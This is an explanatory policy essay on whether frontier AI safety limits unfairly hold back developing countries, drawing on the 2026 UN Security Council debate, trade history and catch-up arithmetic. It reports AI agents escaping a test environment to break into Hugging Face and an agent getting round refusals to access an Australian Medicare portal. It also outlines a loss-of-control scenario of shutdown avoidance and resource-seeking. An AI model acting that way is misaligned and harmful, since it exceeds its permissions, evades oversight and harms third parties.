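# Replies to the charge that frontier AI safety limits pull up the ladder on developing countries

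## What the ladder-pulling charge says and what a reply must show

The ladder-pulling charge is an objection to international limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents argue that the leading countries and companies got ahead without such limits, and that imposing them now would stop others from following. Economists have made the same complaint about tariffs since the nineteenth century, and governments have made it about nuclear weapons since the 1960s. In AI, it mainly concerns developing countries. Apart from China, hardly any of them train advanced models of their own.

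Pakistan made the charge at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speakers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies that build the strongest models. The meeting followed growing calls to slow the technology down, some from inside the industry, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

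Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, did not dismiss those calls. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), the fullest account of the speech, paraphrases him as warning that efforts to pace the frontier should not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held the rest back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could end up shutting countries out of the technology. He also accepted the premise that matters most to advocates of limits, that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. But he saw this as a reason to involve more parties, saying that decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

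Pakistan's position is harder to answer than a flat refusal. Dar came close to endorsing pacing in principle when he said that humans must keep control over how fast AI systems gain new capabilities. In The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), he also welcomes the recognition that competition is driving a race no one can win safely. Gilani (2026), in *Pakistan Urges Measures to Keep AI Out of Global Arms Race*, reports the condition that regulation must not become a way of denying technology to developing countries. Pakistan had raised this worry before the slowdown proposals. In September 2025 its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

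### The ladder, from tariffs to models

The image of kicking away the ladder comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who used it to describe England's trade policy. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), List argued that England had built up its manufacturing and shipping behind tariffs and navigation laws, then preached free trade to everyone else once nobody could compete with it. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang widened the accusation. He argued that nearly all of today's rich countries used tariffs, subsidies and other industrial policies while they were catching up, and that they now press poorer countries to do without them, partly through the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Historians dispute the evidence. Douglas Irwin, for example, objected that Chang studied only countries that grew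 rich and never checked whether countries that stayed poor had used the same policies.

Irwin questions whether tariffs made countries rich. A similar question hardly arises in AI, since nobody doubts that the leaders reached the frontier by training ever larger models. But the cases differ in two other ways. Germany was free to ignore English advice on trade, and it raised its tariffs in 1879. A binding limit on AI would leave countries less freedom, which makes the complaint more serious than List's. On the other hand, German tariffs only cost foreigners sales, whereas people who want limits on AI think a badly controlled model could do grave harm in countries that had no part in building it.

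### What a frontier limit is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make such a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers (weights) that determine the model's output. Further training then makes the model usable. The cost limits the leading developers to a handful of companies, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States and firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Most other countries are at best late developers, meaning that they train no frontier models but might want to.

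A frontier limit is any binding rule that stops, slows or sets conditions on the training or release of frontier AI models. Many proposals start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties to assess risks and report serious incidents. A threshold only determines who must comply, so the burden depends on what the law requires of those developers.

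Safety rules could require developers to get a licence from a regulator before training or releasing a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI at the September meeting. Pacing, by contrast, slows the rate at which frontier models improve without stopping development. A pacing proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set off the September debate. He wanted leading companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown, as The Indian Awaaz describes in *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026).

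Chip controls work because advanced chips come from very few places, and governments with power over the supply can decide who may buy them. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have capped sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Rivalry explains these controls at least as well as safety does. Unlike the other limits, they let a leading state restrict others without anyone else's agreement and without restricting itself.

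Bans are the strictest limits, and might forbid all training runs above a certain size or forbid anyone to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything). A universal ban would apply the same rule to every country that joined.

Not every proposal made in September was a limit. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast reporting of incidents, and that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as one against using AI to develop biological weapons. It is hard to see how an incident-reporting system would hold back developing countries. The charge is strongest against licences, chip controls, and any form of pacing or ban that leaves the leaders with what they already have.

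### The charge at its strongest

If a treaty on frontier AI took effect tomorrow, the leading developers would enter it with trained models, data centres, experienced staff and paying customers, all acquired while no limit applied. Unless the treaty made them give something up, they would keep all of these, which lawyers call grandfathering. Newcomers would need permission to do what the leaders had done without it.

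Compliance costs also favor the largest developers. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and guarding its weights against theft cost roughly as much for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the burden is heaviest for the smallest developers. A regulator would also need to learn what a safe training run looks like, and the only people who could teach it are current or former employees of the leading companies.

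The effect of pacing on latecomers depends largely on whose progress it slows. For example, a leader and a follower might improve at the same speed, with the follower two years behind. If a rule halves both speeds, the follower needs four years instead of two to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader is just as far ahead as before. If the rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in four years. Real progress is not this smooth, and many late developers have not even started, but the distinction still matters because both rules would be called pacing and only the second helps latecomers catch up.

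Coming late may also be a greater disadvantage in AI than it was in textiles or steel. Developers use their current models to help build the next ones, so a lead can grow over time. A country without its own models can pay for API access to a model that runs on its owner's computers, but the owner can withdraw that access. Critics add that powerful states have promised before to share a technology in return for restraint, and that latecomers have little reason to trust such an offer given the nuclear record.

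Critics who make the strongest form of the charge accept that AI is dangerous and that some limit may be necessary. They object that the parties who gained most from having no limits would write the limits, and would write them to keep those gains.

### Motive, effect and authority

The charge combines three separate claims, and much of the argument over it consists of one side answering a claim the other did not make.

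The motive claim is that leaders support limits to protect their position. There is some evidence for this. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) points out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for slower development while pushing ahead with their own. That fits a wish to freeze the field while ahead, but it fits equally well with a less cynical explanation, that each company would gladly slow down if its rivals did but fears being the only one to do so. Bengio rejects that defence. According to Stanciuc, he told the Council that the race is "the product of choices" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to.

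The leaders disagree about limits, though, which counts against the motive claim as an account of them in general. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. The US government, whose country is home to most of the leading developers, was hostile. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If a treaty on frontier AI were a way to secure American primacy, one would expect Washington to want it. The motive claim does fit chip controls, which a leading state plainly uses to stay ahead of a rival.

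The effect claim is that limits would preserve the leaders' position, whatever anyone intends. The United States, which has the largest lead, has also used this claim to argue against rules on its own companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) quotes the remark as evidence of Washington's deregulatory stance.

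To establish the effect claim, a critic has to compare a future with the limit to one without it, and critics often skip the second. Uribe Terán, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, traces those countries' risk of marginalisation to gaps in infrastructure, resources and technical capacity. These gaps already exist without any frontier limit in force. A country that could not afford a frontier training run loses little, at least for now, from a rule against such runs. It may lose a good deal from a cap on the chips it can buy, because the same chips run hospital software and train small models in local languages. The effect claim therefore has to be made for each limit and each country, rather than for "AI regulation" as a whole.

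The authority claim is that the people whom a limit binds had no say in it, and it does not depend on whether the limit does any harm. Even if a rule were wise, even-handed and very little burden to late developers, a government could still object that nobody had asked it. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo objected at the same Council session to norms that developing countries had too little part in making. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a partial answer in November 2026, when he told the Council that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to make binding rules. If the leading developers'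 governments settled the limits among themselves and then presented them in Geneva, the authority claim would still largely hold.

### Why a bad motive is not enough

The claim about motive, taken alone, proves less than any other part of the charge. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in American regulation that he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the same laws because these closed their legal competitors for the day. We can't judge from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday closing was good policy. Similarly, DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support international controls at a time when it stood to sell the substitutes, but its commercial interest didn't make the chemicals any less harmful.

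A motive is a reason to discount a company's word, not to ignore it. When a company says its own product might be catastrophically dangerous, and would gain from the rules that follow if governments believe it, its word alone is weak evidence. Stanciuc reports Bengio acknowledging that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt. But some evidence doesn't come from those companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The case for concern therefore no longer rests on the word of interested parties, though the incident does not show that a catastrophe is coming, still less that a licence or a slowdown is the right response.

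Considering motive also helps us decide which parts of a rule to examine. If leading companies help to draft a threshold, we have reason to check whether it falls just above what they have already done.

The critics have interests too. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that Dar praised in the same speech, and China is a leading AI developer with its own reasons to oppose rules made in Washington. These interests don't make Dar wrong about gatekeeping, just as OpenAI's market position doesn't make Altman wrong about risk.

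### What a reply has to show

A reply can defeat one of the three claims and leave the others untouched. Proof that uncontrolled AI threatens every country would give late developers a strong reason to want some limit, and it would weaken the suspicion that talk of risk is only a cover. But it would not show that a particular limit spares their prospects or that they helped write it. In the speech, Dar accepts the shared risk and makes the complaint anyway. Giving every state an equal vote on a treaty would largely answer the authority claim, but the treaty might still lock in the leaders' advantage with the losers' consent. That consent would not remove the disadvantage, though it would change how much the disadvantage matters, since a government may knowingly accept a worse position in exchange for safety, money or access.

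A reply to the charge must therefore show three things: which claim it answers (motive, effect or authority), what evidence supports it, and under what conditions it holds. Some replies rest on treaties with decades of history, others on offers that nobody has yet had to honour. Defenders of limits most often leave out the conditions. For example, "the leaders will slow down first" answers the effect claim only if the leaders' obligations start before anyone else's, outsiders can check that the leaders have slowed, and the leaders face consequences if they have not.

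## The reply that catastrophic AI risk reaches every country

Defenders of frontier limits usually begin by arguing that a developing country that trains no frontier models still bears part of the risk from the models that others train, so a rule that makes those models safer protects that country too. Dar accepted this point at the Security Council, but the two sides disagree about how much follows from it.

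The argument is that an AI catastrophe could do grave harm far from the company where it began, and a late-developing country could not keep that harm out with its own laws. The country would suffer at least as badly as the leading countries, and perhaps worse, because it has fewer resources to rebuild with. A limit that makes the catastrophe less likely therefore benefits the late-developing country too, and is worth having if the benefit is larger than what the country gives up.

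### Famine in countries that did not fight

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a danger that a few states create and every state faces. Bombs dropped on cities start firestorms, and the soot rises into the upper atmosphere, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University modelled the effect on food supplies. In their worst case for a war between India and Pakistan, 500 warheads kill 164 million people directly, and about 2.5 billion people have no food by the end of the second year. The model uses populations from 2010, when India and Pakistan together had about 1.4 billion people, so at least a billion of those without food must live in other countries. For a war between the United States and Russia, the number without food exceeds 5 billion.

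Every country is exposed to the effects of a nuclear war, some far more than others, and neither distance nor staying out of the fighting gives much protection. In the same India–Pakistan scenario, the cooling reduces the food available in Pakistan by about a fifth and in China by more than four fifths, because it does the most damage to farming at higher latitudes. These figures leave out the damage the bombs would do to Pakistan's farms and roads. African and Middle Eastern countries that import their grain would go hungry once exporters stopped selling, while Australia and New Zealand would do comparatively well.

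Other modellers dispute the numbers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, contrasts them with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The Rutgers team also assumes that all international food trade stops. In their model, that would leave about 5% of the world's people without enough food even without a war.

The parallel supports little more than the first step of the argument about AI. About 12,500 nuclear warheads exist, and physicists broadly understand how smoke blocks sunlight. Nobody has seen an AI system cause anything comparable, so defenders of limits have to explain how one could.

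### How an AI catastrophe would cross borders

People who make this reply usually describe three pathways, and the evidence for each is different. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of that evidence. More than 30 countries and organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil, nominated the panel that advised its writers. The report takes no side on policy.

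The first pathway is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, explains how this might happen. Several of its writers belong to the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that human evaluators approve of. Evaluators sometimes approve of the wrong thing, so the system may learn a goal slightly different from the one the developers intended. If the system can make long-term plans, it then has reason to avoid shutdown and to gather money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. It also has reason to disempower people who get in its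 way, and at worst everyone dies.

National borders would not interrupt this sequence. Software can run on rented servers in any country and act through networks that everyone uses. A government that had never bought anything from the developer would have no contract to cancel or machine to switch off. Wealth would not protect a country in the worst case, human extinction. But Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

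The second pathway is a pandemic that someone starts deliberately with an AI model's help. A model that answers expert questions might let a novice make a dangerous pathogen, or might let an expert work faster. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. They also say it is hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, still stop would-be attackers.

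Travellers carry contagious diseases between countries, and closing borders only delays the spread. Scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in late November 2021. Many governments banned flights from the region within days, but by mid-December 77 countries had found cases. The same pandemic is the clearest evidence that poorer states recover more slowly. At the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with only about one in ten in low-income countries.

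Cyberattacks, the third pathway, have the strongest evidence and the least extreme consequences. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-backed groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The same software runs nearly everywhere, so a flaw found in one country exists in nearly all the others. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret until someone leaked the agency's tool. Within days the worm had locked computers in about 150 countries. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

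Poorer states have fewer cybersecurity specialists and less money for backup systems. When a criminal gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems in 2022, the president declared a national emergency. But a country whose hospitals keep paper records loses less when networks fail. Probably fewer than 10% of people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI, which also limits the disruption. The claim that poor countries would suffer more is therefore strong for pandemics, mixed for cyberattacks, and irrelevant to extinction.

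The second step of the argument, that domestic law cannot keep the danger out, is stronger. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get round a national block with a virtual private network, which disguises where a user is, and that the data centres running a model may lie outside the government's jurisdiction. In 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They give the example of Myanmar, where internet access rose from under 1% of people in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and where people used new platforms built abroad to spread hatred and worsen ethnic violence.

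### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI system broke into government computers in Australia, a country that had neither trained nor deployed it. OpenAI's researchers had asked the system, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that when government websites refused the agent's requests, it looked for ways around the refusals. It got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

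The harm was small. The portal holds spending statistics rather than patients' records, and investigators had found no evidence that the breach affected any individual. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach worried the government more. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

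In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better.

Two details of the breach matter more to the shared-exposure argument than the damage. First, the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, so a limit would have had to cover training and internal testing. Second, Australia is a rich country with a signals intelligence agency, an AI safety institute and a prime minister who could reach Sam Altman by phone. Even so, the breach revealed a series of gaps in its cyber defences, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. A poorer government might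 never have found the email.

The breach shows that a frontier developer's error can affect a country that had no part in it, and that the country may learn of it late, but it shouldn't be treated as a small catastrophe. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have addressed the delay without slowing anyone's training.

### Whether a limit pays for a late developer

A late developer that accepts all this still has to ask whether a particular limit leaves it better off. A simple inequality shows what the answer depends on. The limit benefits the country if

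Δp × L > q × B + D

On the left, Δp is how much the limit reduces the probability of catastrophe, and L is what the country would lose in a catastrophe. On the right, q is the chance that the country would have trained frontier models without the limit, B is the extra value it would have gained by doing so, and D is what the country loses by waiting longer for the benefits of other people's models.

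Suppose L, everything the country has to lose, is 100, so that each of the other values is a percentage of it. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | Δp × L | q × B + D | Does the limit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: Δp 2%, q 5%, B 10, D 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Delay costs more: D 2 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| Frontier models are worth more: B 30 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| The limit does less for safety: Δp 1% | 1 | 1.5 | No |
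| The country would never have trained them: q 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Small changes in these values reverse the answer. In the starting case, the limit does a country more harm than good once q passes 10%, so a country such as India, with a large technology industry and real prospects of reaching the frontier, may reasonably refuse a limit that Malawi should welcome. For most poor countries, q is close to zero, and the choice depends on whether the gain in safety outweighs the harm from delay. D depends on the type of limit. A cap on the largest training runs leaves today's models in use, so D is smaller than under a cap on chip sales, which also restricts everyday uses.

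D could even be negative. Abungu and colleagues warn that, as AI use spreads, companies in rich countries might bring home and automate the telemarketing and information technology services they have moved to poorer ones. A country that relies partly on such work might gain from keeping it a few years longer.

The inequality measures whether a country gains from the limit's existence, not whether it gains by joining. If the leaders would slow down anyway, a country with no frontier developers gets nearly all of the safety without signing, because its signature hardly changes Δp. Shared exposure therefore gives it a strong reason to want limits on the leaders but a much weaker reason to accept limits on itself.

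Most of the disagreement is about Δp, because a limit can't remove more risk than there is, and experts disagree about how much there is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert on AI risk gave 3%, and months of structured debate hardly changed either group's forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

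In the starting case, whether a limit is worth its cost depends on which of these estimates one accepts. A limit that halved the risk would be worth 2.5 by the surveyed researchers' estimate, well above its cost of 1.5, and exactly 1.5 by the estimate of the tournament's experts. By the superforecasters' estimate, even a limit that removed all the risk would be worth only 0.38. Counting catastrophes short of extinction would raise all three figures, and both polls were taken before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Still, a government that rejects a limit isn't necessarily reckless, because it may accept the superforecasters' estimate.

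### Speculation, poverty and delay

Opponents object that the whole left side of the inequality is guesswork. Nigeria put this view bluntly when it rejected "paranoia" about AI. The objection has force because the evidence is weakest for the most severe harms. The evidence on cyberattacks is good, but a cyberattack does not destroy a country. Loss of control might, and the evidence for that is mostly theory and laboratory tests.

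Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, a disaster may come first. Waiting is risky for a late developer, which does not control how fast the leaders move and may learn of their mistakes late. But the benefits of acting are also uncertain. A limit might drive development to less careful companies, or fail because nobody can check compliance. In either case, Δp would be near zero however dangerous AI is. Defenders therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that a limit would work.

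Critics also argue that poor countries face more urgent harms. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* argues that job losses from AI are still largely speculative in the United States and Europe but already apparent in the Global South, while countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse. The comparison is starker for harms unrelated to AI. Nearly 5 million children die before the age of five each year, most of them in poor countries and many from causes that doctors know how to prevent. A one-percentage-point fall in the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would save about 8 million lives on average, a single time. On these numbers, a health minister could reasonably put the children first.

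Yet the minister rarely has to choose between vaccination and a treaty on frontier training. The treaty takes up diplomats' time and the attention of a few technical experts, who are scarce in poor countries, but it does not take money from vaccination. Poverty is a reason to oppose a limit only if the limit slows poverty reduction, and the inequality already includes that harm as D.

The strongest objection is that delay would lead to more deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If a slowdown caused a one-year delay to a treatment that would have halved those deaths, about 300,000 people who might have lived would die. Defenders of limits sometimes write as if waiting would do no harm.

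It is harder to say how much a frontier limit would postpone such a treatment. Scientists created RTS,S in 1987, and in 2021 it became the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use. Much of the time in between went on trials, funding and official decisions, which a stronger model would shorten only in part. Similarly, the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* finds that the main opportunity for poorer countries lies less in competing at the frontier than in carrying out well-chosen uses of AI in public services. If that's right, D is small for a limit on the largest training runs, so long as poorer countries can keep using existing models, which is not certain when the owner can withdraw access. If future medical advances need the next generation of models, D is much larger, and a poor country with a heavy disease burden would have good reason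 to oppose the limit.

### What shared exposure can justify

Even if the numbers support a limit, critics like Dar can still ask why the danger should justify this particular limit, with these terms and written by these people.

The argument from shared exposure rules out the crudest form of ladder-pulling, a rule that stops newcomers and leaves the leading developers free. Such a rule would restrict late developers but hardly reduce the risk, because the leaders have the most capable models, and one of them had agents that got into other people's systems. But late developers cannot claim a permanent exemption either. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, publishing its weights in Jakarta would be as dangerous as publishing them in San Francisco, and nobody could recall them from either place.

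The difficult case between these is a treaty that stops everyone from training stronger models but lets the leaders keep and sell the ones they have. It might reduce the risk as much as an equal rule would, and a late developer would still gain 0.5 in the starting case above. Its defenders can fairly say that a small gain is better than none, but they could say the same of any terms that left the late developer slightly better off, including terms that gave the leaders nearly all the advantage. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such bargains mutually advantageous exploitation, in which both parties gain but one still takes unfair advantage of the other's need.

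To justify the inequality itself, a defender would have to show that it makes people safer. Inspectors can watch five sites more easily than fifty, so keeping dangerous models in few places may be safer. But that would not mean the companies already there should own those sites or keep all the profit. Defenders may also say that the leaders would refuse an equal treaty. That may well be true, and a late developer might then do best to accept the unequal one, but the reason would be the leaders' bargaining power rather than the danger that everyone faces.

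A country's exposure to the risk is an even worse reason for it to let others write the rules. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, and if AI could kill people in every country, every country has a stake in how it is controlled. Dar drew that conclusion from the shared risk, and the defenders who stress the risk most are least able to deny it.

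Researchers who make this argument on behalf of the Global South ask it to take an active role rather than defer. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) discussed the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risk. In the 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues urge those countries to form coalitions and press the leading companies and Western governments while highly capable AI is still under development. They also call mass deaths in the Global South particularly unjust if the technology that causes them was built in the Global North and mainly benefits people there.

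## The reply that limits can bind the leading developers first

If shared danger can't justify unequal terms, defenders of limits can offer terms that favour countries that are behind. The leading developers would slow down first, and late developers would face no limits until they came close to the frontier. Most late developers would lose nothing, and a few might gain ground. Late developers have reason to insist on that order, because the nuclear powers promised in 1968 to pursue disarmament and have yet to keep the promise.

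### Who falls below a threshold

A compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10^26, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A late developer whose largest training run used 10^24 operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, would be at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. If it sold its model in Europe, it would have some paperwork to do on documentation and copyright, but no systemic-risk duties.

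Neither law slows anyone's training. But a legislature could use the same kind of threshold for a cap or a speed limit, and small developers would be just as exempt.

A late developer would not stay exempt for long if it grew. If its training compute increased fourfold a year, it would pass the European threshold in 20 months and the Californian one in a little over three years. A revenue test would protect it for longer, since a publicly funded laboratory in Lagos could train a very large model well before it earned $500 million.

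### How long catching up takes

Suppose a leader's largest run used 5×10^26 operations, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025, and a follower's used 10^24. The gap is 500-fold. If the leader multiplies its largest run by *l* every year and the follower multiplies its own by *f*, the follower draws level after

T = ln(500) / ln(*f* / *l*) years,

provided that *f* is larger than *l*. Otherwise it never does.

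| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Years until level |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (no limit) | Fourfold | Never |
| Threefold | Fourfold | 21.6 |
| Twofold | Fourfold | 9.0 |
| None (a cap) | Fourfold | 4.5 |
| Twofold | Twofold | Never |

Critics of limits tend to overlook how late developers would fare without one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A developer that started 500 times behind and grew fourfold a year would at best stay 500 times behind. A limit on the leaders alone can therefore give late developers a chance to catch up that they otherwise lack, which is the best answer to the claim that limits preserve the leaders' position.

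Applying the same growth limit to everyone preserves the 500-fold gap, because closing it requires growing faster than the leader, which the limit forbids.

The difference between a cap and a twofold limit is also much larger in money than in years. Under a cap, the follower has to reach 5×10^26 operations. Under a twofold limit, the leader keeps doubling, and the follower catches up at 2.5×10^29. If a chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and the price of computation halves every two years, the follower's last training run costs about $150 million under the cap. Under the twofold limit it costs about $15 billion, nearly half of what Kenya's national government spends in a year. These sums leave out staff, failed experiments and earlier training runs.

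Few developing countries could pay even the smaller bill year after year. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world and leaves little room for expensive industrial policy on AI, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. Fourfold growth is therefore a generous assumption for nearly every developing country except China, and perhaps India and the Gulf states. For the others, limiting the leaders would remove one obstacle, but the main obstacle is a lack of money.

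The wording of the threshold matters too. A law might say that no developer whose runs exceed 10^26 operations may more than double their size each year. A follower growing fourfold a year would reach the threshold after 3.3 years, by which time the leader, doubling each year, would be at 5×10^27. The law would then limit both to doubling, and the follower would stay 50 times behind permanently. A rule meant to spare latecomers would have let them narrow the gap but not close it. To avoid this, the drafters would have to let a follower keep growing faster until it had caught up, or raise the threshold as the frontier moved.

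Computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better methods let developers get the same performance from less computation, and Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If a capped leader kept all such improvements to itself and the follower found none, catching up would take about 18 years instead of 4.5. But many methods spread through papers, published weights and people changing jobs, so the actual time would be somewhere between the two.

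### What the leaders keep

The arithmetic so far represents the leader only by a number of operations, but grandfathering would also let it keep its models, revenue and data.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A cap on the size of training runs would not remove that help.

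Revenue matters most when a cap ends. A leader barred from training larger models can still sell its existing ones and buy chips with the proceeds. If its stock of chips doubled every year, then by the time the follower caught up, the leader would own 22 times as much computing power as it started with. If the cap were then lifted all at once, the leader's next training run could be 22 times the size of the follower's. A temporary pause might therefore bring latecomers no lasting benefit. The remedy is to lift the cap slowly. If the leader could only double the size of its training runs each year, it would need another four and a half years to use all its chips.

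Under a twofold limit, the leader also has a better product to sell every year, while the follower has to raise money for a worse one. If everyone faces the same limit, the leader keeps its customers and income with no prospect of a challenger.

Data are harder to share out. The leading companies copied much of the public web before website owners objected. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that the owners of over a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used collection had barred AI crawlers, most of them within a year. Leaders also hold records of how hundreds of millions of people use their products. A follower could make up for some of the missing data by training on answers from a leader's model, but the leaders' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models that way.

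A treaty could address part of this by making models already in use pass the same safety tests as new ones, suspending the ban on learning from a leader's outputs for developers far below the frontier, and taxing the leaders' revenue for as long as the limit protected them from competition. These terms would be costly for the leaders, so late developers may suspect that the leaders helped write a proposal that omits them.

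### What the ozone treaty did

The best precedent for binding rich countries first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governs the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to stop consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each obligation by ten years, and their deadline for CFCs became 2010.

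Extra time alone did not persuade the largest developing countries. India and China stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on its executive committee, and a vote needs a majority in both groups. The treaty also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on whether they receive the money and technology. Every UN member eventually joined. This history is relevant to the authority claim as well as the effect claim.

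The cost was bearable because CFCs were a small business, about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and substitutes were being developed. Some electronics manufacturers found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. Frontier models, by contrast, are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody sells a substitute that is equally capable and less dangerous.

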